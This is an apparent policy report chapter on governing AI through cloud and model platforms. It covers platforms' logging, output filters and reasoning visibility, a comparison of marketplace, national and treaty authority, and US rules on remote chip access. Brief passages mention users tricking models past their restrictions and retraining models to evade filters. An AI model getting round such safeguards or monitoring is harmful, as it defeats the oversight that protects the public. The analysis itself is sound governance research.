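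Google monitors most of its own models less closely. It may log prompts after a classifier flags them as suspicious, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. They tend to be large organisations, so this logging may miss some of the heaviest users.

Ansari sees these extra layers as an advantage for regulators, because a second company monitors the traffic and the model's developer cannot switch that monitoring off. Google's current terms weaken that claim. Google Cloud states that some developers offer "zero data retention" for certain models, and that a project approved for it is exempt from the addendum. A developer that grants this approval removes the logging that the second layer depends on.

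The terms can also change without any change in the law. An earlier version of the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed Google to keep prompts and outputs for 60 days, the figure Ansari recorded in May 2026, but the limit is now 30 days. An investigator who learned of a suspicious account six weeks after the event would probably find no records now, though they might have under the earlier limit.

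### Four ways to filter

Suppose a legislature requires every platform to filter harmful output. The four vendors in Ansari's study would start from different products:

| Platform | How the filter works | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | A paid layer between the model and the user, with categories of harm and adjustable thresholds | The customer configures it |
| Anthropic | Classifiers on Anthropic's servers can refuse a request or stop an answer | Anthropic |
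| OpenAI | A free moderation service checks text and images the customer submits to it | The customer decides when to call it and what to do with the result |
| Google, for Gemini | Fixed filters for prohibited content, plus adjustable filters in four categories | Google controls the fixed filters and the customer sets the others |

OpenAI could comply by offering its moderation service and Amazon by selling a filter, even if customers used neither. Google's adjustable filters cover hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit material, but customers can set them to block nothing. According to a Google Cloud post, these filters work independently of the Gemini models, so they can catch output from a model that a user has tricked into ignoring its restrictions. Customers lose that protection in any category where they turn blocking off.

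Ansari concludes that a filtering rule cannot apply uniformly and that regulators would have to adapt it to each design. A rule could instead require a result, such as a platform's default settings blocking a given share of a standard set of dangerous requests. That would allow different designs, but someone would have to build the test, keep it secret, update it, and decide whether customers could change the defaults afterwards.

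Comparing the platforms' own figures would not be enough, partly because vendors record refusals differently. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* includes a code for prompts blocked for an unspecified reason.

The platforms also differ in how much of a model's reasoning they reveal. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an overseer can search these for signs of misuse. Anthropic offers the full text, a summary or nothing, and the default for Fable and Mythos is nothing. OpenAI provides only summaries, which it treats as a safety measure. Google displays the reasoning in its own console but sends the customer's software an encrypted version. An auditing method developed on full reasoning text at one platform might therefore be unusable at another.

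### What "currently deployable" means

All ten levers have the top rating on the readiness scale Ansari uses for his twenty inference controls:

| Rating | Definition | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, over roughly two to three years | 2 |
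| Requires R&D | Important components are missing, and may take roughly five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The control is an academic idea that nobody has put into production | 1 |

The top rating is easy to earn, since evidence from one provider can be enough. For sandboxing, the strongest evidence is an OpenAI product that was still in public beta testing when Ansari recorded it. He also rates the reporting of capability tests as deployable, based partly on an OpenAI evaluation service that is due to close on 30 November 2026. Vendors built these products for billing, security and customer convenience, and can withdraw them for commercial reasons.

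The main caveat is that a product's existence is weak evidence that it works against someone trying to defeat it. A filter can screen millions of requests and still fail against a person who has retrained the model to avoid it. Ansari rates effectiveness against adversaries separately, and his ratings are lower for more capable ones.

A product in commercial use may also fail to meet a regulator's standard of proof. A usage record is good enough for an invoice because the customer can dispute the charge. A regulator that used the same record to check the platform would be taking the word of the company it was investigating. Cryptographic evidence could reduce that dependence, but three of the five controls below the top rating are of this kind: attestation that a request ran in a sealed environment, mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer, and a hardware-backed certificate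 for each output.

The count of fifteen is a judgement based on documentation. Ansari searched the vendors' pages for keywords rather than reading them in full, and his evidence on Amazon comes from a single user guide of about 4,800 pages. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty controls. He agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two, signing tool calls and monitoring a model's reasoning. With his ratings for those two, the count would be thirteen, and signing would be the only marketplace lever not yet ready.

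## How does governing through marketplaces differ from national law and from agreements between states?

Suppose a Brazilian company asks an American cloud firm for 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, in a Swedish data centre, for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the European Union's threshold for presumed systemic risk. At $2 per chip-hour, the order would cost about $173 million. The cloud firm could refuse the order, a government could prohibit it, and an agreement between governments could oblige its members to control such orders.

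### One order under three authorities

The cloud firm can turn the order down without any new law, because it controls the chips and a business can generally choose its customers. If it has already signed a contract, the terms usually let it suspend the account. It can act within hours, using the application documents and any measurements it takes once the cluster is running. But it cannot fine the company, search its offices or stop another cloud firm from accepting the same order. If the company thinks the refusal is unfair, it can complain to the cloud firm or, if there is a contract, sue for breach.

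Several governments could claim authority over the order. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds for such claims. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, which gives Sweden a claim. Under the nationality principle, a state has jurisdiction over its citizens and companies abroad, which gives the United States a claim through the cloud firm and Brazil one through the customer. Whether a claim gives a state actual control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

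A government with the right statute can demand records, send inspectors and punish false answers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how such rules might develop. Developers would at first notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as companies do for a rocket launch. A company could challenge a refusal in court. If Sweden prohibited the run, the company could also ask for chips in another country. An American prohibition could cover all of an American cloud firm's data centres, but the company could then turn to a non-American provider.

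An agreement between states would affect the order only indirectly. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to monitor whether each country regulates large training runs properly. Under an accompanying "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The agency would check whether Sweden has rules and inspectors capable of dealing with an order like the Brazilian company's, but would not decide whether the company gets its cluster. The penalty for failing that check would fall on Sweden. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

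*From Compute to Coercion*, a legal paper on AI-enabled operations that fall short of armed force, similarly proposes that states fulfil their international duties of due diligence, where these apply, by regulating compute providers. It doesn't claim that private providers have a general duty of this kind under international law. An international obligation would therefore reach the customer's account through national law and then through the provider.

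| | Marketplace | National law | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Control of the service, and contract | Legislation | Consent of the member states |
| Territorial reach | Wherever the provider sells | The state's territory, and its own companies abroad | Member states; others only through trade |
| Acts on | An account | A firm or person | A state |
| Speed | Hours or days | Often years to legislate; faster once the powers exist | Years or decades to negotiate |
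| Evidence | Applications, bills and measurements; on model platforms, also requests and answers | Whatever the law allows officials to demand | National reports, inspections, and attestations checked by a shared authority |
| Sanction | Refusal, slower service, suspension | Fines, prohibitions, loss of a licence, prosecution | Loss of access to chips or other benefits |
| Appeal | Whatever the provider or contract offers | Usually a court | Negotiation between states; a firm depends on its government or national courts |

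### Ansari's count of levers

Ansari compared these authorities for model-access platforms rather than chip rental. He rated what each of his twenty inference controls could contribute under national regulation, agreements between states, marketplaces and industry self-regulation, in which companies voluntarily adopt common rules. A control is a "lever" where it is central to what the authority can do, "supporting" where it adds another layer of defence, "irrelevant" where the authority cannot use it, and "blocked" where the arrangement itself rules out something the control needs.

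| Control | National regulation | Agreement between states | Self-regulation | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metering, account identity, licensing, output filters, rate limits, suspension (six controls) | Lever | Supporting | Supporting | Lever |
| Regional restriction | Lever | Lever | Irrelevant | Lever |
| Signing of tool calls | Supporting | Lever | Supporting | Lever |
| Action permissions, sandboxing (two) | Supporting | Irrelevant | Supporting | Lever |
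| Reporting of capability tests | Supporting | Lever | Supporting | Supporting |
| Monitoring of inference spread over several sites | Supporting | Lever | Irrelevant | Supporting |
| Attestation that a request ran in a sealed environment | Supporting | Lever | Blocked | Supporting |
| Monitoring of a model's reasoning | Supporting | Supporting | Lever | Supporting |
| Counting of reasoning and stored tokens, records of the sources a model retrieved (two) | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |
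| Mathematical proof of an answer, hardware-backed certificate (two) | Irrelevant | Supporting | Blocked | Irrelevant |
| Workload classification, power monitoring (two) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Total levers | 7 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The marketplace can use the most controls because a platform runs the systems on which they operate. It already meters requests, sets quotas and routes traffic, so it can change a setting without anyone's permission. A national regulator can compel platforms to use most of the same controls. Ansari gives action permissions, sandboxing and signing only a supporting role for the regulator, because he thinks a platform is better placed to configure such details than a legislature is to write them into law.

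Agreements between states do better on verification. Suppose a Swedish regulator receives a signed statement that an approved model answered a request in a Texan data centre. The signature is little use unless the regulator trusts whoever controls the signing key. States that set up a shared body to check such keys could accept each other's evidence. They could also pool their records of cross-border inference, since any one regulator would miss most of it.

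Monitoring a model's reasoning is the one lever available to self-regulation, because companies can agree to reveal more of that reasoning without a law. The three blocked controls need an independent verifier, which Ansari's definition of self-regulation excludes. He accepts that an industry body with accredited auditors could earn higher ratings.

The marketplace has all seven of the national regulator's levers, plus signing, action permissions and sandboxing. In a separate comparison with hardware controls, Ansari finds no hardware counterpart to these three or to output filtering. Without those four, the marketplace and the regulator have six levers each, so the count gives no reason to think that the cloud firm has more ways than a government to control the Brazilian company's training run.

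The number of levers also doesn't measure how well they work. Ansari gives the example of monitoring inference across several sites, which he calls a lever for agreements but rates weak against a dishonest operator. The total gives a rate limit the same weight as the power to suspend a customer. Ansari assigned all eighty ratings himself, and a second rater checked some of his readiness scores but none of these ratings.

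The marketplace column is also closer to current practice than the agreements column. The platforms exist and sell versions of all ten marketplace controls. The five levers for agreements include attestation, which none of the four platforms offered for model requests in May 2026. Much of the value of these levers depends on a verification body that states have not yet created. In his discussion, Ansari describes mathematical proofs and hardware-backed certificates as irrelevant or blocked in every setting, but his matrix rates both as supporting for agreements. The total of five is best read as an estimate of what an agreement could use if states built the necessary institutions.

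### Whether the marketplace is a separate authority

The same companies appear in two columns of the matrix, with ten levers as marketplaces and one under self-regulation, although they would use the same meters and filters in both. The counts differ because a platform can impose conditions on its customers, who must accept them or leave. Under self-regulation, companies make promises about their own conduct, and nobody can force them to join or comply. The ten levers therefore measure a platform's power over its customers. The self-regulation result is more relevant to concerns about the platform itself.

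Power over a customer also does not give a provider a reason to use it. The cloud firm would give up $173 million in revenue by refusing the Brazilian order. It might do so to protect its reputation or because its own policy forbids such work, but an obligation to refuse usually comes from law. Ansari's definition of marketplace governance includes this dependence on law, since he describes governments as acting through the platforms.

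Providers can also restrict customers when national law does not require it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no explicit authority required American providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that the customer might later misuse. A provider could still have closed that customer's account immediately. Google's extra terms for advanced models likewise show that a platform can introduce its own controls, and later weaken them, without legislation.

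The marketplace is thus a separate place to intervene, and sometimes the only one available at short notice, but it is much less often a separate source of obligation. Legislation can supply what contracts tend to lack, including a duty to act, protection for providers that act in good faith, and a hearing for the customer. A proposal to govern through marketplaces that includes none of these leaves the decision whether to act to each provider's commercial judgement.

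### The comparison with banks

Governments have used private firms in this way before. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks check customers and report suspicious payments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". That comparison depends on whether compute resembles money closely enough and whether the financial rules have succeeded.

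Banks and compute providers both keep detailed records for their own purposes, and both can refuse service. Ansari considers financial monitoring the closest of the three precedents he examines, the others being drug safety and aviation. He concludes from it that customer checks can work on a large scale when the law clearly defines which firms must carry them out, and that regulators need to keep adjusting the thresholds that trigger a report.

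Banking rules are coordinated through a large international structure that has no equivalent for compute providers. The Group of Seven, a forum of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. According to Egan and Heim, it issues 40 recommendations, which members put into national law, and lists countries with inadequate safeguards so that others can treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. The Egmont Group connects 166 financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive and analyse banks' reports. Ansari argues that the financial rules have survived cross-border evasion only because of this coordination.

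Evasion would also take a different form. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, which is now a crime called structuring. A large training run is harder to split. If the threshold for a customer check were 10²⁵ FLOP, the Brazilian company would have to divide its order among at least 13 providers, with about 3,000 chips at each, and then make the clusters train one model together. Heim and colleagues think that few providers could supply enough chips and that finding enough of them unnoticed would be even harder. Their argument weakens as training methods that need little communication between sites improve, and it doesn't apply to inference, because a customer can divide requests to a finished model among many accounts.

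A bank also has a clearer idea than a compute provider of what to look for. It reports money that may come from a crime or finance one, whereas training a large model is legal in most places. A provider could follow a list of warning signs but would often have no crime to suspect. This also makes international agreement harder. Heim and colleagues note that most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorist financing, while some might deliberately offer lax AI rules to attract business, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

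Intervention can also achieve more in banking than in compute marketplaces. A bank that freezes an account keeps the money from the customer, whereas a developer cut off during a training run may already have copied its model.

Figures on confiscated money give a discouraging picture of how well the financial rules work. FATF president Elisa de Anda Madrazo said that authorities confiscate less than 2% of criminal proceeds worldwide, and that almost 80% of countries have a low or moderate level of effectiveness at recovering assets (Hearty, *FATF president says countries are not confiscating the proceeds of criminal activity*). The Royal Gazette cites an estimate from Interpol and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime of less than 1%. Both estimates depend on the total income from crime, which nobody can observe directly. There are also successes, such as a case FATF describes in which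 more than 40,000 victims recovered 91% of their losses from a fund of confiscated assets.

These figures are weak evidence about customer checks in particular, because confiscation also depends on police, prosecutors and courts. A bank can do its part well without anyone recovering the money. The estimates also leave out criminals whom banks turned away or who never tried to open an account. For compute, where the aim is to deny a service, the number of such criminals would be the most useful figure.

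Evidence on what happens to banks' reports is more directly relevant. The Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) examined evaluations of how well countries use financial intelligence. It found that a key factor was how much law enforcement agencies use what financial intelligence units send them. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which oversees banks' reporting, has proposed moving from "check-the-box" compliance to a focus on results, according to a news item listed in AMLP Forum's *Moneyval committee says that states need to improve criminal asset recovery*.

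A report about the Brazilian order would accomplish little unless an agency had the staff and legal power to investigate it. In finance, Egan and Heim note, the American budget for 2024 provided $229 million for the same network, including funding for 350 staff. A compute authority could be much smaller, but its staff would need to understand training runs well enough to tell a suspicious order from an ambitious one. Finance shows that governments can make private firms collect information about customers, but not that collecting it is enough to stop a determined customer.

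### Providers with interests of their own

A cloud firm that trains its own models often competes with the customers it checks, whereas a bank rarely does. If the firm received the Brazilian order, it would learn that a possible rival was planning a large training run, how large, and when. It could delay the order for commercial reasons and call the delay a security review. The customer would struggle to prove otherwise, especially if the rules let the firm keep secret the warning signs it looks for.

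A provider might also be too lenient with a customer it has invested in, or join that customer in the false reporting that Heim and colleagues warn about. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, opened an inquiry into partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic.

Heim and colleagues expect compute oversight to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply to a small number of very large customers. This narrow scope reduces the cost of the rules for the rest of the market, but it doesn't deal with providers' conflict of interest, because very large customers are the ones most likely to be a provider's rivals or investees.

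Their proposed remedies are more convincing. These include inspections and licences for providers, and a register of chip sales that would let officials compare the chips a provider bought with those it reported. Rules could require some independence between providers and the developers they serve, and competition authorities could restrict the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. A provider that broke the rules might also lose access to new chips.

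Ansari's other two precedents, aviation and drug safety, suggest how to divide responsibilities between institutions. In aviation, airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions. He argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. He also recommends separating reporting from liability, so that firms can disclose failures without incriminating themselves. In drug safety, regulators run their own systems for collecting reports of side effects, so they need not rely on manufacturers to pass them on. A compute regulator could likewise accept reports directly from a provider's employees and customers.

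All these remedies require a public authority with power over the provider, so they address the objection only if national governments also regulate the marketplace itself.

Customers also have trouble finding out who made a decision. Ansari observes that a platform hosting another company's model can add controls that the business using the model can neither configure nor appeal. The Brazilian company might have a similar difficulty if it had bought its chips through a reseller. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", the limit on what a firm can see beyond the companies it has contracts with. The cloud firm might know only the reseller, and the Brazilian company might not know which of the two had refused it. A right of appeal would be of little use unless someone had to say who made the decision and why.

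### Whose law reaches the chips

Marketplace governance also gives power to the countries where the providers have their headquarters. This affects compute sovereignty, a state's ability to control the computing power it depends on. Drawing on earlier research, Ansari distinguishes three levels of compute sovereignty: where the machines are, which country the provider comes from, and which country the chip vendor comes from. In the Brazilian case, the machines are in Sweden, but the provider and the chip vendor are American. Sweden can tax, inspect or close the data centre, while the American government can give orders to the company that runs it and restrict its supply of new chips.

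To estimate how common such arrangements are, Richardson and colleagues compiled 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total investment value. Among projects with reported AI applications, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, though the researchers think this understates their role because information from China is scarce.

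These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which represented 36% of the value. American companies operated about three-quarters of the remaining value, but the missing operators might have a quite different mix of nationalities. The estimate is good enough to show that data centres are often not under local control, but it is less reliable as a measure of how much foreign compute the US government could direct.

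Cloud firms have responded to concerns about foreign control by selling products labelled "sovereign". According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the global cloud market. Amazon and Microsoft offer a sovereign cloud for the European Union, and Google promotes similar services there. But *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) points out that American providers remain subject to the CLOUD Act, which can require them to hand over data they store abroad. Chinese providers must cooperate with their country's intelligence agencies, so a provider that stores data in Sweden, for example, is still under its home country's jurisdiction.

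The imbalance is greater for poorer countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of AI chips in public clouds that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI capacity. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations that control compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. If these organisations also enforce AI rules, their influence will grow.

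One reply is that marketplaces can also give other countries some influence. Ansari argues that for much of the world, control over the use of finished models is the only effective leverage. A country with no large clusters can still set conditions for platforms that sell to its residents. That leverage depends on the size of its market, because a platform may leave a small country rather than rebuild its service. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* offers another reply, that providers could use the same abilities to monitor customers and restrict access on behalf of a shared institution. This would change who directs the providers, but it requires governments or communities with enough power to take that role from the current owners.

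Heim and colleagues suggest a more modest arrangement between allies. The cloud firm would report the order to the government of the customer's country, here Brazil, which would share some of the information with the US government. This could reduce conflicts over privacy. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States for not protecting Europeans' privacy adequately. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider customer checks for cloud firms incompatible with privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring what users do would be legally and commercially viable on the necessary scale. The objection is weaker for a check on a few companies placing orders worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, though it would still collect the owners' home addresses.

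### Customers who move elsewhere

If American providers began refusing orders like the Brazilian company's, customers could move to providers in countries with weaker rules, and the riskiest customers would have the most reason to do so. Heim and colleagues warn that such moves would reduce the stricter countries' market share and how much their governments can see.

Some evidence suggests that cloud customers rarely change providers. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who say that European governments and businesses seldom manage to switch a service, even between American suppliers. But a long-established service may have years of data and software built around one provider's products, whereas a training run has a fixed length and the customer has to move little besides its code, training data and saved weights. The Brazilian company's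 main obstacle would be finding another cluster of 40,000 chips, and the difficulty would depend on how scarce the chips are at the time.

Heim et al. and Belfield propose that states controlling the supply of advanced chips sell them only to countries that enforce common rules. A country offering lax oversight would then find it hard to build large clusters. There is a precedent in finance, where countries must comply with FATF standards to have unimpeded access to the American banking system. Belfield adds that many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

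Such a club's leverage would depend on its members' lead in chipmaking. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that restricting sales could damage the American chip industry, and that countries building their own computing capacity may have less interest in common rules. A country that left the club or refused to join could also keep using the chips it already had. The threat to withhold new ones would work best where data centres need frequent upgrades and no outside supplier offers a close substitute.

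## What have governments and chip suppliers required of compute providers?

American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical information. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia receives none of these. It sends its code and data over a network and gets results back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, issued an advisory opinion that such a service fell outside its rules. It took the same position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software,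 or technology to the user".

The gap became important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of these chips, as data centres in the region sold computing time to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not state whether renting chips to such an entity counted, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips that could not be exported to them without a licence.

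The table lists the main American attempts to close the gap, with their status at the end of November 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds, or would bind | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule, January 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Verify foreign customers and report some training runs | Proposed; no binding duty by spring 2026 |
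| Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Obtain a licence for exports worldwide, with caps and exceptions | Never enforced; formally rescinded |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Chip exporters | Look for signs of prohibited training and diversion | Guidance only |
| Remote Access Security Act | Cloud providers and others who give remote access | Obtain a licence where BIS requires one | Passed by the House, waiting in the Senate |
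| Interim rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Check customers; obtain a licence for large rentals to certain companies | In force |
| Nvidia's limit, reported November 2026 | Buyers of Nvidia chips | Rent no more than half their chips to Chinese firms | Private condition, known from press reports |

### Identity checks and country caps

Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. The department's January 2024 proposal combined the two. It would have required American providers to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. A Chinese customer with accurate identity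 documents could have kept renting compute unless the department imposed a further restriction.

Trump revoked the second order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, noted that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers, although both administrations had proposed one.

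The diffusion framework of January 2025 instead tried to control where the chips went. It measured them in total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allied countries could have imported unlimited quantities, while applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

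Data-centre operators would have needed to plan their sites around these groups. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a single authorisation that would have let an American or allied company build in many countries if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Without a licence, a buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s.

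BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from industry and allied governments. In guidance issued at the same time, it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover models for ordinary commercial use. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each.

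A year later, BIS addressed purchases by overseas subsidiaries. JBizNews' *U.S. Closes Loophole That Allowed Advanced AI Chips to Reach Chinese Firms* (2026) reports guidance of 31 May 2026 that chip sales to companies headquartered in China need a licence, wherever the buyer is located. The guidance concerned chip buyers, so it did not settle how the rules apply to renters.

### A bill to regulate access itself

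On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then issue licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise people who gave it without one. The bill sets no threshold of chips or computation and no procedure for checking customers, so BIS would have to write those rules.

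Senators from both parties sponsor a companion bill, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* counted about 31 days left on the Senate's calendar. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation in the next one.

### The interim rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect on publication three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether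 to issue the rule.

The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while other summaries count 22. Following an executive order, the Bureau's text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

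The National Law Review article converts the threshold to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Renting 758 H100s at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year, and at 40% utilisation they would take about 380 days to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The American rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than those Egan and Heim proposed to check. Unlike their threshold, it measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, so a customer could rent 700 H100s for years without reaching it.

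Several definitions decide which rentals count:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the capacity of separate sites if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a digital network connects them. An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing one pool of chips between buildings. A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers might avoid it, though training one model across all three would be harder.
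- **Access "to or for" a company.** A customer from an unrestricted country counts if it trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this requires more investigation of customers. A model-access platform that rents chips and sells answers to Chinese companies could therefore bring its landlord under the rule.
- **Commercial recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to systems used only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. A Chinese retailer could use rented chips to choose which shoes to show a shopper, but an assistant that wrote replies to the shopper would not qualify. Katten warns that the preamble and the exception conflict on whether existing operators need a licence for such systems after 90 days.

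It is less clear whether BIS counts different customers together. WilmerHale's account combines all restricted companies at a site, so ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold. Katten describes the test in terms of a single company and advises data centres to track each customer group. A data centre with many small Chinese customers could therefore exceed the threshold on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's.

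The new control does not cover chips inside the United States because, as the National Law Review article points out, they have not been exported and the rule refers to foreign data centres. A Chinese company could still rent the same hardware in Virginia without triggering the control. The identification rule proposed in 2024 would have covered the American provider in that case. The Remote Access Security Act might also cover it, since the Act would regulate access wherever the chip is.

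### Who has to check the customer

Before shipping to a foreign data centre, a chip seller is to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt, get a licence or give up the sale.

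The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes a requirement that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba identify their end users. In practice, a data centre that thinks it has no such customers still has to check, because its supplier needs evidence that it has none.

A data centre operator also needs a licence if, after delivery, it begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. This applies even if the operator took no part in importing the chips, and WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

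The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications for rented chips case by case. Katten writes that direct sales to restricted countries and companies still face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited route for less powerful chips going to China or Macau. That route dates from January 2026, when *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026) opened case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. A Chinese company that wants newer chips may therefore have a better chance of a licence if it rents them, though how much better depends on decisions BIS has not yet made.

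### Five countries with extra licensing

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of use or quantity. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the rule's official summary lists only the first five countries.

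An exporter needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must report to BIS each month. Each report contains the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports would give officials part of the chip register that Heim and colleagues wanted, though only for American-owned recipients in those countries. The exemption also favours American cloud firms over local competitors, which must wait for a licence to buy the same chips.

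BIS can add countries to the list. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status under American export controls, and sanctions on the companies involved. This arrangement resembles the club of chip-supplying states that Belfield proposed, except that the United States alone sets the conditions and decides who has met them.

### Penalties and legal doubts

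The Export Control Reform Act sets most of the penalties for breaking the rule. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For an unlicensed shipment of 758 H100s, at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about $45 million. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which may be worse for a data centre that depends on regular deliveries of American chips.

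BIS argues that some past rentals were already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" as having always covered a restricted company that remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong argument that it lacked fair notice, although those opinions dealt with the cloud service and the 2023 rule deals with the purpose of the export.

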